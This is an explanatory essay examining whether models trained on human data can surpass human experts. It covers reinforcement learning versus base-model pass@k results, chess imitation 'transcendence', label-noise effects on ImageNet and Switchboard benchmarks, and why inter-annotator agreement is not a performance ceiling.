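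One checked proof of a problem that specialists have failed to solve for decades is enough to show that AI has passed the best people on that problem, however many failures go unreported. Unreported failures matter more for the claim that AI is better at mathematics in general. Open problems are also a biased sample for testing that general claim, because a problem stays open only if people have failed to solve it. Two equally able groups with different strengths could each solve problems that had defeated the other.

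### New ability, or the same ability used more reliably?

Reinforcement learning might add less than these results suggest. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that it only makes a model more likely to produce solutions that were already within reach of the *base model*, which has had pretraining but no reinforcement learning.

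They tested this with pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. Suppose a base model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts, and reinforcement learning raises that to 60%. The trained model is then 30 times as likely to succeed on a single attempt. But with 128 attempts, the base model has a 1 − 0.98¹²⁸ chance of at least one success, or about 92%. If the training had taught the model to solve new kinds of problem, it should still do better than the base model when both get many attempts.

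The trained models did better on one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts per problem rose into the tens or hundreds. With 32-billion-parameter models and 128 attempts, the base model solved about 9% more of the problems in the Minerva test. In one training run, single-attempt success rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved in 256 attempts fell. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. When the researchers read the base model's answers to 25 of the hardest problems it had solved in one test, they found at least one valid solution for 24 of them.

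Yue and colleagues found that copying a stronger model did extend the range of problems a model could solve. A small model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, beat its base model however many attempts each was given. This fits the idea that training data sets the ceiling, since better examples raised it. But most of the models they tested had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, and they left open whether much more reinforcement learning would change their results.

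Later experiments found exceptions. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model with 4 billion parameters solved none of 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each, which implies an average success rate below about 1 in 4,000. After reinforcement learning in several stages, it solved all 100. However, the puzzles belonged to one narrow family, and the model had trained on 742 others of the same kind.

*Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that the share of problems a trillion-parameter model could solve in 1,024 attempts rose early in training and then levelled off, while its success on a single attempt kept improving. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), models improved on both one attempt and 256 attempts when a teacher helped them with problems at the edge of their ability. The teacher adds outside knowledge, so this result is compatible with the original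 objection. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes a middle position in which reinforcement learning mostly improves reliability on problems the base model can already solve, but may produce new behaviour near the limit of the model's ability.

Even if Yue and colleagues are right, their finding does not show that such models must stop at the human level. It concerns the limits of the base model, which can combine ideas from millions of authors in ways that none of them tried. If a base model produces a new proof once in a million attempts, training that makes the proof common would let it pass people using only what it could already do.

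The distinction also matters less on long problems. If a base model gets each step of a 20-step proof right half the time, and the steps are independent, it completes the proof in about one attempt in a million. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds in 36% of its attempts. Better reliability on familiar steps can therefore turn a problem that is out of reach in practice into a fairly easy one.

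### Compute, search and effort

Outcome training was rarely the only difference between the systems in these comparisons. AlphaGo Zero and its human-trained control both trained for three days, but AlphaGo Zero also had to generate 4.9 million games by self-play. If each game lasted about 200 moves, that is roughly a billion moves, with 1,600 simulations for each. The control needed none of that computation because it learned from games people had already played. The larger network that trained for 40 days had no human-trained counterpart.

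Search also accounts for much of the best systems' strength. In DeepMind's tests, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with five seconds of search per move, but its network alone rated 3,055. The original AlphaGo, which had beaten the European champion using search, rated slightly higher at 3,144. Outcome training alone did not put the network clearly above the best people. AlphaGo Zero's advantage over the control trained on human games is better evidence for the value of self-play, because both systems used search.

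AI can search in mathematics too. Chaudhuri and colleagues also tested a basic system in which a language model wrote a proof, Lean checked it, and the model tried again. It repeated all the successes on the Erdős problems, though it cost more on the hardest ones. Some of AI's recent success in mathematics may come from making many attempts with a reliable checker, which could help even a model that had only learned to copy people.

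Researchers also had little reason to make the copying systems as strong as possible. DeepMind trained AlphaStar's imitation agents mainly to supply varied strategies for the next stage, so a team that cared only about imitation might have achieved a rating above 3,699. AlphaGo's 2016 comparison best avoids these problems, because both networks had the same design, one began as a copy of the other and neither used search, though the winner had still received extra training. The 2026 mathematics results lack a control in which the same models, without reinforcement learning, work on the same problems with the same number of attempts and access to Lean.

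## How can a model beat the people whose data it learned from?

One chess model learned from nothing but human games and played better than anyone it had copied, which the human-data ceiling seems to rule out. As an argument, the ceiling runs as follows:

1. Training rewards a model only for reproducing what people do, so a perfectly trained model gives each answer as often as people give it.
2. A model that answers as people do scores what those people score on average.
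3. A group's average can't exceed the score of its best member.
4. Therefore the model can't beat the best of the people it learned from.

Step 3 is arithmetic, but the first two steps depend on three conditions. The model has to answer by drawing at random from the probabilities it learned, everyone in the data has to be equally likely to answer every question, and the data has to contain only people's own answers.

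David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that imitation alone is unlikely to produce superhuman ability in many important areas, because new theorems and technologies lie outside existing human data. A model that learns to match experts' reasoning also learns their mistakes. A model trained on the physics of 300 years ago would have reasoned in Newtonian terms, and people got past Newton by testing predictions against the world.

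Silver and Sutton think human ratings also limit how good a system can get. If experts rate a proposal before anyone tries it, the system can't discover a strategy that the experts underrate. They make an exception for people who report results, such as how a cake tasted, because that feedback is based on the outcome rather than a judgment of the recipe in advance.

### A perfect imitator is only average

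Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, turned the ceiling argument into a theorem. They call everyone who supplies data an "expert", including weak chess players. There are k experts, and a randomly chosen one answers each question. Expert i gives answer y to question x with probability fᵢ(y|x). With unlimited data, a model trained to predict the answers learns the average of these probabilities:

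f̄(y|x) = (1/k) × [f₁(y|x) + … + fₖ(y|x)]

Each answer earns a reward according to how good it is, and R(f) is the average reward of whoever answers according to f. Averaging the probabilities also averages the rewards, so

R(f̄) = (1/k) × [R(f₁) + … + R(fₖ)] ≤ the largest R(fᵢ).

Zhang and colleagues call it "transcendence" when a model beats its best expert. Their Proposition 1 shows that, in the setting they consider, a perfect imitator can't do this because it scores the average of its experts. If three experts score 60%, 70% and 80%, the imitator scores 70%. A larger model or more data wouldn't help in this setting, since the proof already assumes a perfect fit to unlimited data.

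### Low temperature works like a vote

The proof also assumes that the model draws its answers at random from the probabilities it learned. A model that assigns a blunder a 10% probability will play it one time in ten. Developers can change this with a setting called *temperature*, written τ. Usually, the software raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, lower values favour the most likely answer, and near 0 the model gives that answer almost every time.

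Suppose two players face a chess position with one good move. Both find it 45% of the time. Otherwise the first player makes mistake A and the second makes mistake B. A model trained equally on both would behave like this:

| Temperature | Mistake A | Good move | Mistake B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.5% | 45.0% | 27.5% |
| 0.5 | 21.4% | 57.2% | 21.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 98.6% | 0.7% |

Each player chooses a bad move more often than not, but they make different mistakes, so the good move is still the most common. If both players made mistake A, it would be the most common move, and lowering the temperature would make the model worse than either player.

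Under Proposition 2, the model beats its best expert at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if always giving the most popular answer would beat that expert. Zhang and colleagues then prove that this happens in two simple cases.

Proposition 3 covers a single expert who knows the best move but sometimes picks at random. If the expert picks randomly among ten moves 30% of the time, they play the best move 73% of the time and each of the others 3% of the time. A model trained on the expert's moves almost always plays the best one at a low enough temperature, so it beats the expert.

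Proposition 4 covers specialists who are perfect in their own fields and guess elsewhere. With four specialists and ten possible answers, the right answer gets 32.5% of the probability and each wrong one gets 7.5%. Each specialist scores 32.5% on an even mix of questions, while the low-temperature model scores close to 100%. Both proofs assume that wrong guesses are spread evenly, so that no wrong answer becomes popular, but real mistakes are seldom spread this way.

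### What a vote cannot remove

If five judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the chance that at least three are right is

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 94.2%.

The French mathematician Condorcet proved in 1785 that if each member of a group is right more than half the time, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

Now suppose that all five make the same mistake on 10% of cases. Each must then be right on 88.9% of the remaining cases to be right 80% of the time. If their errors on those remaining cases are independent, the majority is right on 98.8% of them, or 89.0% of all cases. Even a million such judges would be right only 90% of the time. The shared error lowers the five-judge panel's accuracy by about five percentage points, although each judge is as accurate as before.

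Judges can share errors without talking to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that people who vote in secret still see the same evidence and use the same concepts and methods, all of which can mislead them together. In a version of Condorcet's theorem that allows for this, as the group grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the shared circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither side.

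Sampling at low temperature can make an error more frequent when experts share it. For example, a model trained on older backgammon games and sampled at low temperature would have made the slotting mistake more consistently than the experts did.

### The chess experiment

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained three small language models, with 50 million parameters each, on games from an archive of about a billion played on the chess site Lichess between January and October 2023. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, and the other two had limits of 1300 and 1500. The models learned to predict the next character in a written record of the moves. They were given no board or rules, and no reward for playing well. Each model then played 100 games against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal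 move in five tries.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The first model was therefore rated about 500 points above the best players in its data, and under the Elo formula it would be expected to score about 95% against them. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

To find out where the improvement came from, the team also took 100 games by the 1000-limit model and used Stockfish to compare each move it played with 100 moves drawn from the same model at temperature 1. Low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points, mostly through relatively large gains in a few positions. It also raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's top move from 22.6% to 29.6%. Voting should produce this pattern if weak players mostly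 make reasonable moves and their occasional blunders differ from player to player.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity in its data. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes extra random mistakes, but that the same relationship doesn't hold between 1500-rated and 2000-rated players. To check, they measured how evenly players divided their choices among the legal moves in positions that had come up more than 100 times. The choices became less varied as the rating limit rose, which would leave fewer scattered mistakes for a vote to remove.

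The evidence for this explanation is thin. It comes from only three models, and the diversity measure mainly covers openings and endgames because most middlegame positions occur only once. Less variety could also mean that stronger players more often agree on the right move. Such a small model, playing without being shown the board, may also be unable to get much beyond 1500 whatever it learns from. Training a far larger model on the same three sets of games would help distinguish these explanations.

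If diversity is the reason, imitation should help less as the people in the data get better. Voting could lift a model from the level of ordinary practitioners towards that of the best, then stop helping once most of the remaining mistakes are ones that practitioners share. That would look like a stall near expert level. The chess models don't test this directly, because even a rating of 1500 is far below the best human play. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model's success at removing noise is not evidence that it can find solutions beyond a human expert's ability.

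### Choosing the right expert

A model can also beat the people it learned from because each person answers some questions more often than others. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025) calls this *skill selection* and distinguishes it from *skill denoising*, which a vote achieves.

Suppose a lawyer is right on 90% of legal questions and 50% of medical ones, and a doctor has the opposite strengths. Each scores 70% on an even mix of the two. If each writes 90% of the published answers in their own field, a model that imitates those answers exactly scores 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86% in both fields. It beats both people at temperature 1, without any voting. If each instead wrote 90% of the answers in the other's field, the model would score only 54%.

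Abreu and colleagues prove that an exact imitator of two experts, a and b, can beat both only if the expert who knows more about a question also tends to be the one who answers it. Formally, let r be an expert's expected reward on a question and g the probability that this expert answers it. The average of (rₐ − r_b) × (gₐ − g_b) over the test questions must be positive.

They tested these ideas on an invented world of people, places and other entities linked by facts. Simulated experts with partly wrong beliefs wrote paragraphs about this world, and they trained GPT-2, an early language model, on those paragraphs. In the denoising test, each expert had only 20% of the facts right, and the experts' errors were independent. A model trained on paragraphs from 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. When it instead sampled answers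 at temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts'.

To test selection, the team split the facts into 5,000 topics. Each expert knew 1% or 10% of all the facts and wrote more often about familiar topics. With enough experts, the model became almost perfectly accurate, and it did better the more closely the experts kept to what they knew. The simulation shows that selection can work when people write more often about what they know, but it doesn't measure how often they do that in real text.

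Tom Cunningham described the same mechanism two years earlier in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023). He observes that a language model answers questions about water like a hydrologist, but questions about astrology like an astrologer. On subjects where the most talkative people are the least accurate, such as conspiracy theories, he expects imitation to produce worse answers than the average person would give.

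Cunningham also separates four standards that a "superhuman" model might meet. Its error could be smaller than:

- the average person's error;
- the error of everyone's averaged answer;
- the error of the best single person;
- the error of whichever person does best on each question.

He thinks removing noise and combining specialists can easily meet the first three. The last is much harder, because the model must sometimes give a better answer than anyone in its data could.

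### Answers that nobody in the data knew

A model can sometimes beat the people whose data it learned from by combining facts that different people know. Cunningham proves this with a small linear model, which a farming example can illustrate. Suppose a crop's yield depends linearly on three treatments. Ann has seen a yield of 8 with all three and 4 without the second. Bob has also seen 8 with all three, and 6 without the third. Neither knows the yield with only the first treatment. A model that learns from both their records can work out that leaving out the second lowers the yield by 4 and leaving out the third lowers it by 2, so the yield with only the first should be 8 − 4 − 2 = 2.

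This works only if the effects of the treatments add up, so the model needs a correct assumption about the world as well as the data. It also helps that Ann and Bob recorded only what they had seen. If Bob had added a guess of 1 for the case where Ann saw 4, a model that averaged the two would answer 2.5 and do worse than Ann. Cunningham also shows that a model generally does worse than a person it learned from if that person wrote down only part of what they had observed.

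Abreu and colleagues tested a similar route, *skill generalization*, with questions that take two steps to answer. For example, one expert might know where a singer was born and another might know who is mayor of that town, but neither could name the mayor of the singer's birthplace. The team trained a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on single facts and on 80,000 two-step facts that individual experts knew. They then tested it on two-step questions that crossed from one expert's field to another's.

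The model got 34% right, compared with 20% for a baseline that used simple shortcuts. It answered single-fact questions almost perfectly, so the difficulty was in combining facts. More varied wording in the training paragraphs raised the score to 37%. Letting the model write out the middle step raised it above 60%, because each step was then a question that some expert could answer. Accuracy also rose steadily with the number of two-step examples in training, but these were limited to what single experts knew.

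Abreu and colleagues show how a model can filter, choose between and combine what people know. They acknowledge that their framework doesn't cover *skill discovery*, which leaves open whether imitation could produce a skill that isn't built from people's skills in one of these ways.

Cunningham adds that a model can also beat people by drawing on their *tacit knowledge*, which they use but can't explain. Many people can recognise a persuasive argument or a beautiful picture that they couldn't have produced, and a model that learns their judgements can search for something they would rate highly. Cunningham cites a model trained on people's ratings of summaries. People preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time, although he cautions that the human writers may not have been aiming at the same criteria. Training on ratings raises the limit from what people can write to what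 they can recognise as good. Silver and Sutton's objection still applies, since raters will mark down good work that they fail to appreciate.

### Predicting more than the writer knew

Human writing also records things that the writers couldn't have predicted. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of the sixteenth-century astronomer Tycho Brahe. Brahe spent years recording the positions of the planets but never found the laws that govern their motion. Johannes Kepler later worked out from Brahe's data that the planets move in ellipses.

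Suppose a model is trained to predict each position of Mars that the astronomer Tycho Brahe will write down next. It scores better if it predicts where Mars will actually be, so training favours anything inside the model that captures the planet's motion, even though Brahe didn't understand that motion. The argument that a model can't surpass the people it learned from fails here because Brahe's notebook contains information about where Mars actually was, as well as his opinions.

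The example shows that training can reward a model for knowing things the writer didn't, but not that a real model will learn them. According to the supplement, language models trained on orbital paths failed to apply Newtonian mechanics. A model may predict well by learning patterns that hold only for the orbits it was trained on.

Even a model that had learned the true pattern might not give answers that reflect it. Cunningham expects a model asked "where will Venus be on June the 16th?" to answer as a person would, errors included. But he expects the same model to complete an unfinished observation record for that date with the position that its better understanding predicts. If he is right, an imitation-trained model's performance depends partly on whether users ask it for people's beliefs or for a record of events.

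### When more human data cannot help

These ways past the ceiling all need useful information somewhere in the data. Rodriguez Dominguez (2026), in *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck*, argues that without it, a model's error has a floor that no amount of data or computation can lower. The proof makes three main assumptions:

1. All the model's information about the right answers comes from people.
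2. Training finds a model that fits the human signals as well as possible.
3. Every such model does worse on the true task than the best available model, by at least some gap γ greater than zero.

The trained model's extra error therefore stays at γ or above, but the third assumption already includes this gap. So the theorem doesn't show that human supervision always leaves an error floor. It applies where people's errors pull the best-fitting model away from the truth, as shared errors do. Rodriguez Dominguez also lists random label noise as a source of the floor, which is doubtful, because independent noise around the right answer can average out with enough data.

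The experiments are small and do little to establish a floor. In one, a scoring system had to pick the correct solution from pairs of answers to school mathematics problems. It was right 69.6% of the time using only a score based on human judgement. It was right 100% of the time using a signal that marked correct final answers, but that result was guaranteed because the signal came from the answer key.

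In another test, small models learned from people's choices between chatbot replies. With human data alone, they picked the preferred reply 40% to 44% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. One model's accuracy rose from 34.9% to 45.7% as its training set grew from 2,000 to 16,000 examples, so it had not clearly leveled off.

*NL-PAC* (2026) derives a minimum error rather than assuming one. Suppose two possible sets of right answers differ on a proportion D of cases, and the supervision would look the same whichever set was true. Any learner's expected error must then be at least D/2 for one of the two sets, however many examples it gets. Picking one of the sets at random gives an expected error of exactly D/2 whichever set is true.

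Suppose the five judges in the shared-error example would give the same verdicts on the disputed 10% of cases whether they were right or all mistaken. A model that copies their verdicts makes no errors on those cases if they are right, but is wrong on 10% of all cases if they are mistaken. No method that uses only the verdicts can guarantee an expected error rate below 5%. More verdicts of the same kind wouldn't help, but recorded outcomes for enough of the disputed cases could show whether the judges were right.

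## How do wrong labels limit what is learned and what is measured?

A model can often learn the right answers even when most of its training labels are wrong, but wrong test labels distort its score however good the model is. Both effects matter for image classification and speech transcription, where researchers announced human-level results in 2015 and 2016.

### How a faulty answer key changes a score

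Suppose a model gives the true answer with probability a, a share e of the test's labels are wrong, and each question has K possible answers. The model can earn a mark by being right on a question with a right label, which has probability a(1 − e). It can also earn one by being wrong on a question with a wrong label, if it happens to pick the same wrong answer. Model and label are both wrong with probability (1 − a)e, and they coincide one time in K − 1. Therefore

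measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e / (K − 1).

This assumes that the labellers' errors are independent of the model's, and that wrong labels spread evenly over the wrong answers.

On a yes-or-no test with 10% wrong labels, a model that is right 95% of the time scores 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86%, and a perfect model scores 90%. The last five points of improvement in accuracy therefore raise the score by only four points, and anyone who trusts the labels will think the perfect model can still improve by ten.

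Independent label errors bring models' scores closer together without changing their order, as long as the error rate e is below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes. They also lower the expected score of every model that does better than chance. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) similarly argues that a model's accuracy against an answer key pooled from several people's labels can serve as a lower bound on its true accuracy.

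The bound fails if the model makes the same mistakes as the labellers. Let p be the chance that a model matches a right label and m the chance that it matches a wrong one, so that its score is (1 − e)p + em. On the same yes-or-no test, where e = 0.1, a perfect model has p = 1 and m = 0 and scores 90%. A model with p = 0.98 and m = 0.6 scores 0.882 + 0.06 = 94.2%, although it is right only 92.2% of the time. A model outscores the perfect one whenever it matches more wrong labels than it misses right ones.

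### What training filters out

Random errors in training labels do surprisingly little damage, because they largely cancel. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained networks to read handwritten digits after adding 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. About 11 of every 101 labels were right, compared with about 10 if all of them had been random. The best network read 91% of the digits correctly on a test set with clean labels.

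A network can learn the right label as long as it is the most common one. In another experiment, with 20 noisy labels for each clean one, Rolnick and colleagues made certain wrong digits more likely than others. Accuracy barely changed until the most common wrong label was almost as common as the right one. Noisier labels did require more data. With ten random labels per clean one, a network needed about 2,000 clean examples to reach 90% accuracy, and with 50 it needed about 10,000.

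When a wrong label becomes more common than the right one, a model learns the error. Dakka, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Automated detection of poor-quality data*, deliberately mislabelled pictures of aeroplanes, boats, motorcycles and trucks, spreading the errors evenly over the three wrong classes:

| Wrong labels in training | Right label's share | Each wrong label's share | Accuracy on a clean test |
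|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 98.8% |
| 30% | 70% | 10% | 94.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 16.7% | 87.7% |
| 70% | 30% | 23.3% | 47.4% |
| 80% | 20% | 26.7% | 15.3% |

In the last row, the networks scored below the 25% expected from guessing. A network doesn't always learn the correct label, even when it is the most common one. With two classes, cats and dogs, 30% wrong labels cut accuracy from 99.2% to 63.1%. Dakka and colleagues work for a company and were testing its method for removing bad data, so they had some interest in showing that noise is harmful. Still, their results suggest that a network can fail to recover the majority answer from a limited training set.

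### How good are people at ImageNet?

ImageNet's builders searched the web for the name of each class and asked crowd workers whether the object appeared in each picture the search returned. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) describes problems with the resulting labels. A picture of a desk with a monitor and a keyboard got only one label, which depended on the search that had found it. Workers judged one name at a time, so they accepted "passenger car" for a school bus. Some classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", are duplicates.

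The claim that AI passed people on ImageNet in 2015 relied on a test that allowed five guesses per picture, which can let a system avoid hard distinctions. ImageNet has five classes of turtle, so a system that recognises a turtle can name all five and be marked correct.

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, compared people and models more fairly by allowing one guess and accepting any valid label. Three of them spent three months checking 182,597 distinct predictions from 72 models. They found that 18.2% of the ImageNet pictures had more than one correct label. Five people then practised on 3,000 other pictures, with a 400-page guide to the classes and advice from a dog-show judge, before labelling 1,000 ImageNet test pictures.

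The five people scored between 91.9% and 97.3%, and the best model scored 95.5%. On the 590 classes of inanimate objects, the best person scored above 99% and the best model reached 95%. All five people beat the models of early 2015 by 3 to 9 points, so the earlier claims of superhuman accuracy were premature on this measure. The human scores may be slightly too high, because the five labellers also wrote the paper and helped decide which answers counted as correct. But on a second set of pictures, collected in the same way, their scores changed by at most one point, while every model's score fell by 5 to 8 points.

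### How many ImageNet labels are wrong?

Estimates of the label error rate range from 3% to 20%, mostly because researchers count different things as errors. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used the predictions of ResNet-50, an image-classification network, to flag 5,440 of 50,000 labels as suspicious. They then showed each flagged picture to five crowd workers. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) trained seven people to relabel the whole set.

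| What counts as a wrong label | Source | Share of pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Most workers chose the same replacement | Northcutt and colleagues | 2.9% |
| Fewer than three of five workers backed the label | Northcutt and colleagues | 5.8% |
| Experts saw any problem, including a second valid label | Northcutt and colleagues | about 20% |
| The label matches no object that the annotators marked | Volkov and colleagues | about 12% |

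The 20% figure is extrapolated from a sample. In more than half of the faulty cases among unflagged pictures, the original label was correct but another label was too. The 12% figure includes 3.8% of pictures that show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes, so no answer can be right for them.

### Did the models learn the errors?

Beyer and colleagues built a better answer key by having five crowd workers judge up to eight candidate labels at a time for each disputed picture. Against this key, the original ImageNet labels scored 90.02%, while two models trained on ImageNet and other data scored 90.55% and 90.54%. The models were slightly more accurate than the original labels, as Rolnick and colleagues' experiments would suggest.

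The same models had also learned the labellers' habits. More than three quarters of the "desktop computer" pictures also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A system that picked one of the correct names at random would match the original label 29.9% of the time, but two leading models matched it 71.1% of the time. Beyer and colleagues calculated that a one-point gain on the old labels corresponded to a gain of 0.86 points on the new labels for the weaker half of their models, but only 0.51 for the stronger half. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) found a similar pattern. In nearly a third of pictures with several objects, the label did not name what people saw as the main object, yet models predicted that label far better than chance.

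Volkov and colleagues' figures suggest how often a leading model repeats a labelling error. The team replaced wrong labels on 4,150 pictures. EVA-02, a network trained on ImageNet labels, matched the original label on about 43,940 pictures, but at most about 42,570 of those pictures were labelled correctly. It therefore gave the wrong original label on at least 1,370 of the 4,150, or about a third. Some of those pictures show lookalike species that a model might confuse without having learned the mistake from its training labels.

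A comparison with GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, supports the same conclusion. EVA-02 led by 96.9% to 80.9% on single-label pictures whose original labels were right, but GPT-5.4 led by 46.1% to 35.6% on those whose original labels were wrong. This comparison may favour GPT-5.4, because the annotators saw suggestions from similar general-purpose models while labelling.

Northcutt and colleagues found a larger reversal that is harder to interpret. Correcting the labels left the overall ranking of 34 models unchanged. On the mislabelled pictures alone, however, the corrections moved a large network called NASNet from first place to 29th and the small ResNet-18 from last to first. The test favours networks that resemble ResNet-50, because the team took its proposed corrections from that network. ResNet-50 itself came second. The team leaves the cause of the reversal open.

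Cleaning the training data gives more direct evidence that label errors hold models back. Beyer and colleagues removed the roughly 10% of training pictures whose labels didn't match a strong model's predictions. Trained on the original data, ResNet-50 scored 82.9% on the new key after 270 passes through the data, but 81.6% after 900. Trained on the cleaned data, it scored 83.7% and 83.3%. The wrong labels lowered its score more with longer training, by 1.7 points after 900 passes compared with 0.8 after 270.

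### How many of the models' mistakes were real?

Nearly half of a leading model's apparent mistakes on ImageNet were not clearly mistakes. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, reviewed all 676 pictures that their model, ViT-3B, got wrong on Shankar and colleagues' multi-label test. A panel of five judged that in 298 cases (44%) the model was right, the answer was unclear or the label was faulty. In one case, the model called a yellow car a taxi. The reviewers recognised a bridge in the background, looked up that city's taxis and agreed that the car was one.

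Faulty labels had hidden much of the model's progress, but the remaining 378 mistakes were real. The panel called about 40% of them major, meaning obviously wrong to a person who understood the classes.

The review raised ViT-3B's score from 96.3% to 97.9%. On the 1,000 pictures that people had also labelled, it and a second model, Greedy Soups, now beat the best person overall:

| | All classes | Animals and other organisms | Objects |
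|---|---|---|---|
| Best person | 97.4% | 95.4% | 99.0% |
| ViT-3B | 97.8% | 97.4% | 98.1% |
| Greedy Soups | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.8% |

Greedy Soups beat the best person by 12 pictures, and ViT-3B did so by four. The method also favoured the models. The panel reviewed a picture only when a model disagreed with the answer key, so it missed errors that a model and the key shared.

The choice of answer key now affects measured error rates more than the differences between leading models do. By Vasudevan and colleagues' count, the best models of 2022 got about 2% of pictures wrong. Under Volkov and colleagues' key, EVA-02, the top scorer in a much newer comparison, got about 9% wrong. Vasudevan and colleagues let the existing pictures define each class, whereas Volkov and colleagues renamed and redefined classes where the old names didn't fit. Researchers can still use ImageNet to identify a poor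 model, but not to determine how far the best models are from perfect.

### The Switchboard dispute

In speech transcription, researchers disagreed about how many mistakes people make. The usual measure is the *word error rate*, which is the number of words a transcript gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words in a reference transcript. The main test used two sets of recorded telephone calls. In Switchboard, strangers discuss an assigned topic, and in CallHome, friends and relatives talk freely.

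Microsoft researchers announced that their system had reached human level. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, reported these word error rates, which IBM soon challenged:

| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Professional transcribers, measured by Microsoft | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

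IBM's system made fewer errors than Microsoft's professional transcribers, but IBM did not claim parity. IBM had hired its own transcribers, and *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) reports that people did considerably better than Microsoft had found. By IBM's measurements, its system was close to parity on Switchboard but had not reached it, and parity on CallHome was "a distant dream". The human error rate IBM measured must therefore have been below its system's 5.5% on Switchboard and far below its system's 10.3% on CallHome.

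The two companies tested people on the same recordings, so a system could be at human level or well short of it depending on which company's transcribers it was compared with. The gap was wider for CallHome, where IBM's researchers also saw a weakness in the systems' training data. Almost all of it came from conversations like those in Switchboard, so the systems had little training on informal calls between relatives.

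Speech recognition also shows that a system can become more accurate than its training labels. Xiong and colleagues note that their system had a far lower error rate than the transcripts it learned from. Transcribers' mistakes are probably random enough for training to filter out many of them.

The dispute over whether speech recognition had matched humans continued after the original claims. *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022) cites one paper that claimed superhuman recognition of conversational speech and another that revisited the question of parity. The Microsoft and IBM results are too old to show where speech recognition stands in 2025 and 2026, and their test recordings date from an evaluation in 2000. A convincing comparison between humans and current systems would need new recordings, careful professional transcribers and a reference transcript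 more accurate than those produced by either the transcribers or the systems.

### Does agreement between annotators set a ceiling?

Many researchers assume that a model can't score higher than the rate at which annotators, the people who label data, agree with each other. Researchers still made this claim in September 2026. *Problem Formulation Outweighs Loss-Function Choice in Deep-Learning Cervical Vertebral Maturation Staging* (Tokatlı, 2026) studied models that judge a patient's skeletal maturity from neck X-rays. It states that disagreement among observers limits the accuracy of any model trained on their labels.

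In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) used simulations to test the claim that a model's performance can't exceed the agreement between annotators, and rejected it. For example, suppose two annotators answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, but a perfect model would agree with each of them 80% of the time.

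More generally, if each annotator is right with probability r and the model with probability a, the model's agreement with an annotator exceeds the annotators' agreement with each other by

(a − r)(2r − 1).

When r is above one half, this is positive exactly when the model is more accurate than the annotators. The 68% therefore marks human level, and a model can exceed it. The highest expected score against one annotator's labels is 80%, the 1 − e in the test formula.

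Agreement also depends on who does the labelling. For the X-rays that Tokatlı used, two junior orthodontists agreed on the stage 36.3% of the time. Two senior colleagues then relabelled the set together and agreed on more than 90% of the 1,000 images. If agreement set a ceiling, these images would have two very different ceilings, depending on which pair labelled them.

Shared errors make the calculation wrong because they raise agreement without raising accuracy. Suppose the two annotators are still each right 80% of the time, but make the same mistake on 10% of cases and err independently on the rest. They now agree on about 82% of cases. A perfect model still agrees with each of them only 80% of the time, so it seems to fall just short of human level. A model that has learned the shared mistake but is right about everything else agrees with each annotator 90% of the time, ten points more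 than the perfect model.

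## Why did medical image reading stay close to radiologists' level?

Software for reading mammograms spent about two decades at or below the level of a typical radiologist. By 2026, AI working alone had caught more cancers than a typical British reader, but nobody had shown that it was better than the best readers. Mammography is a good field for working out whether a poor result is due to the system or to the way it was tested, because a biopsy or a few years of follow-up usually shows who had cancer.

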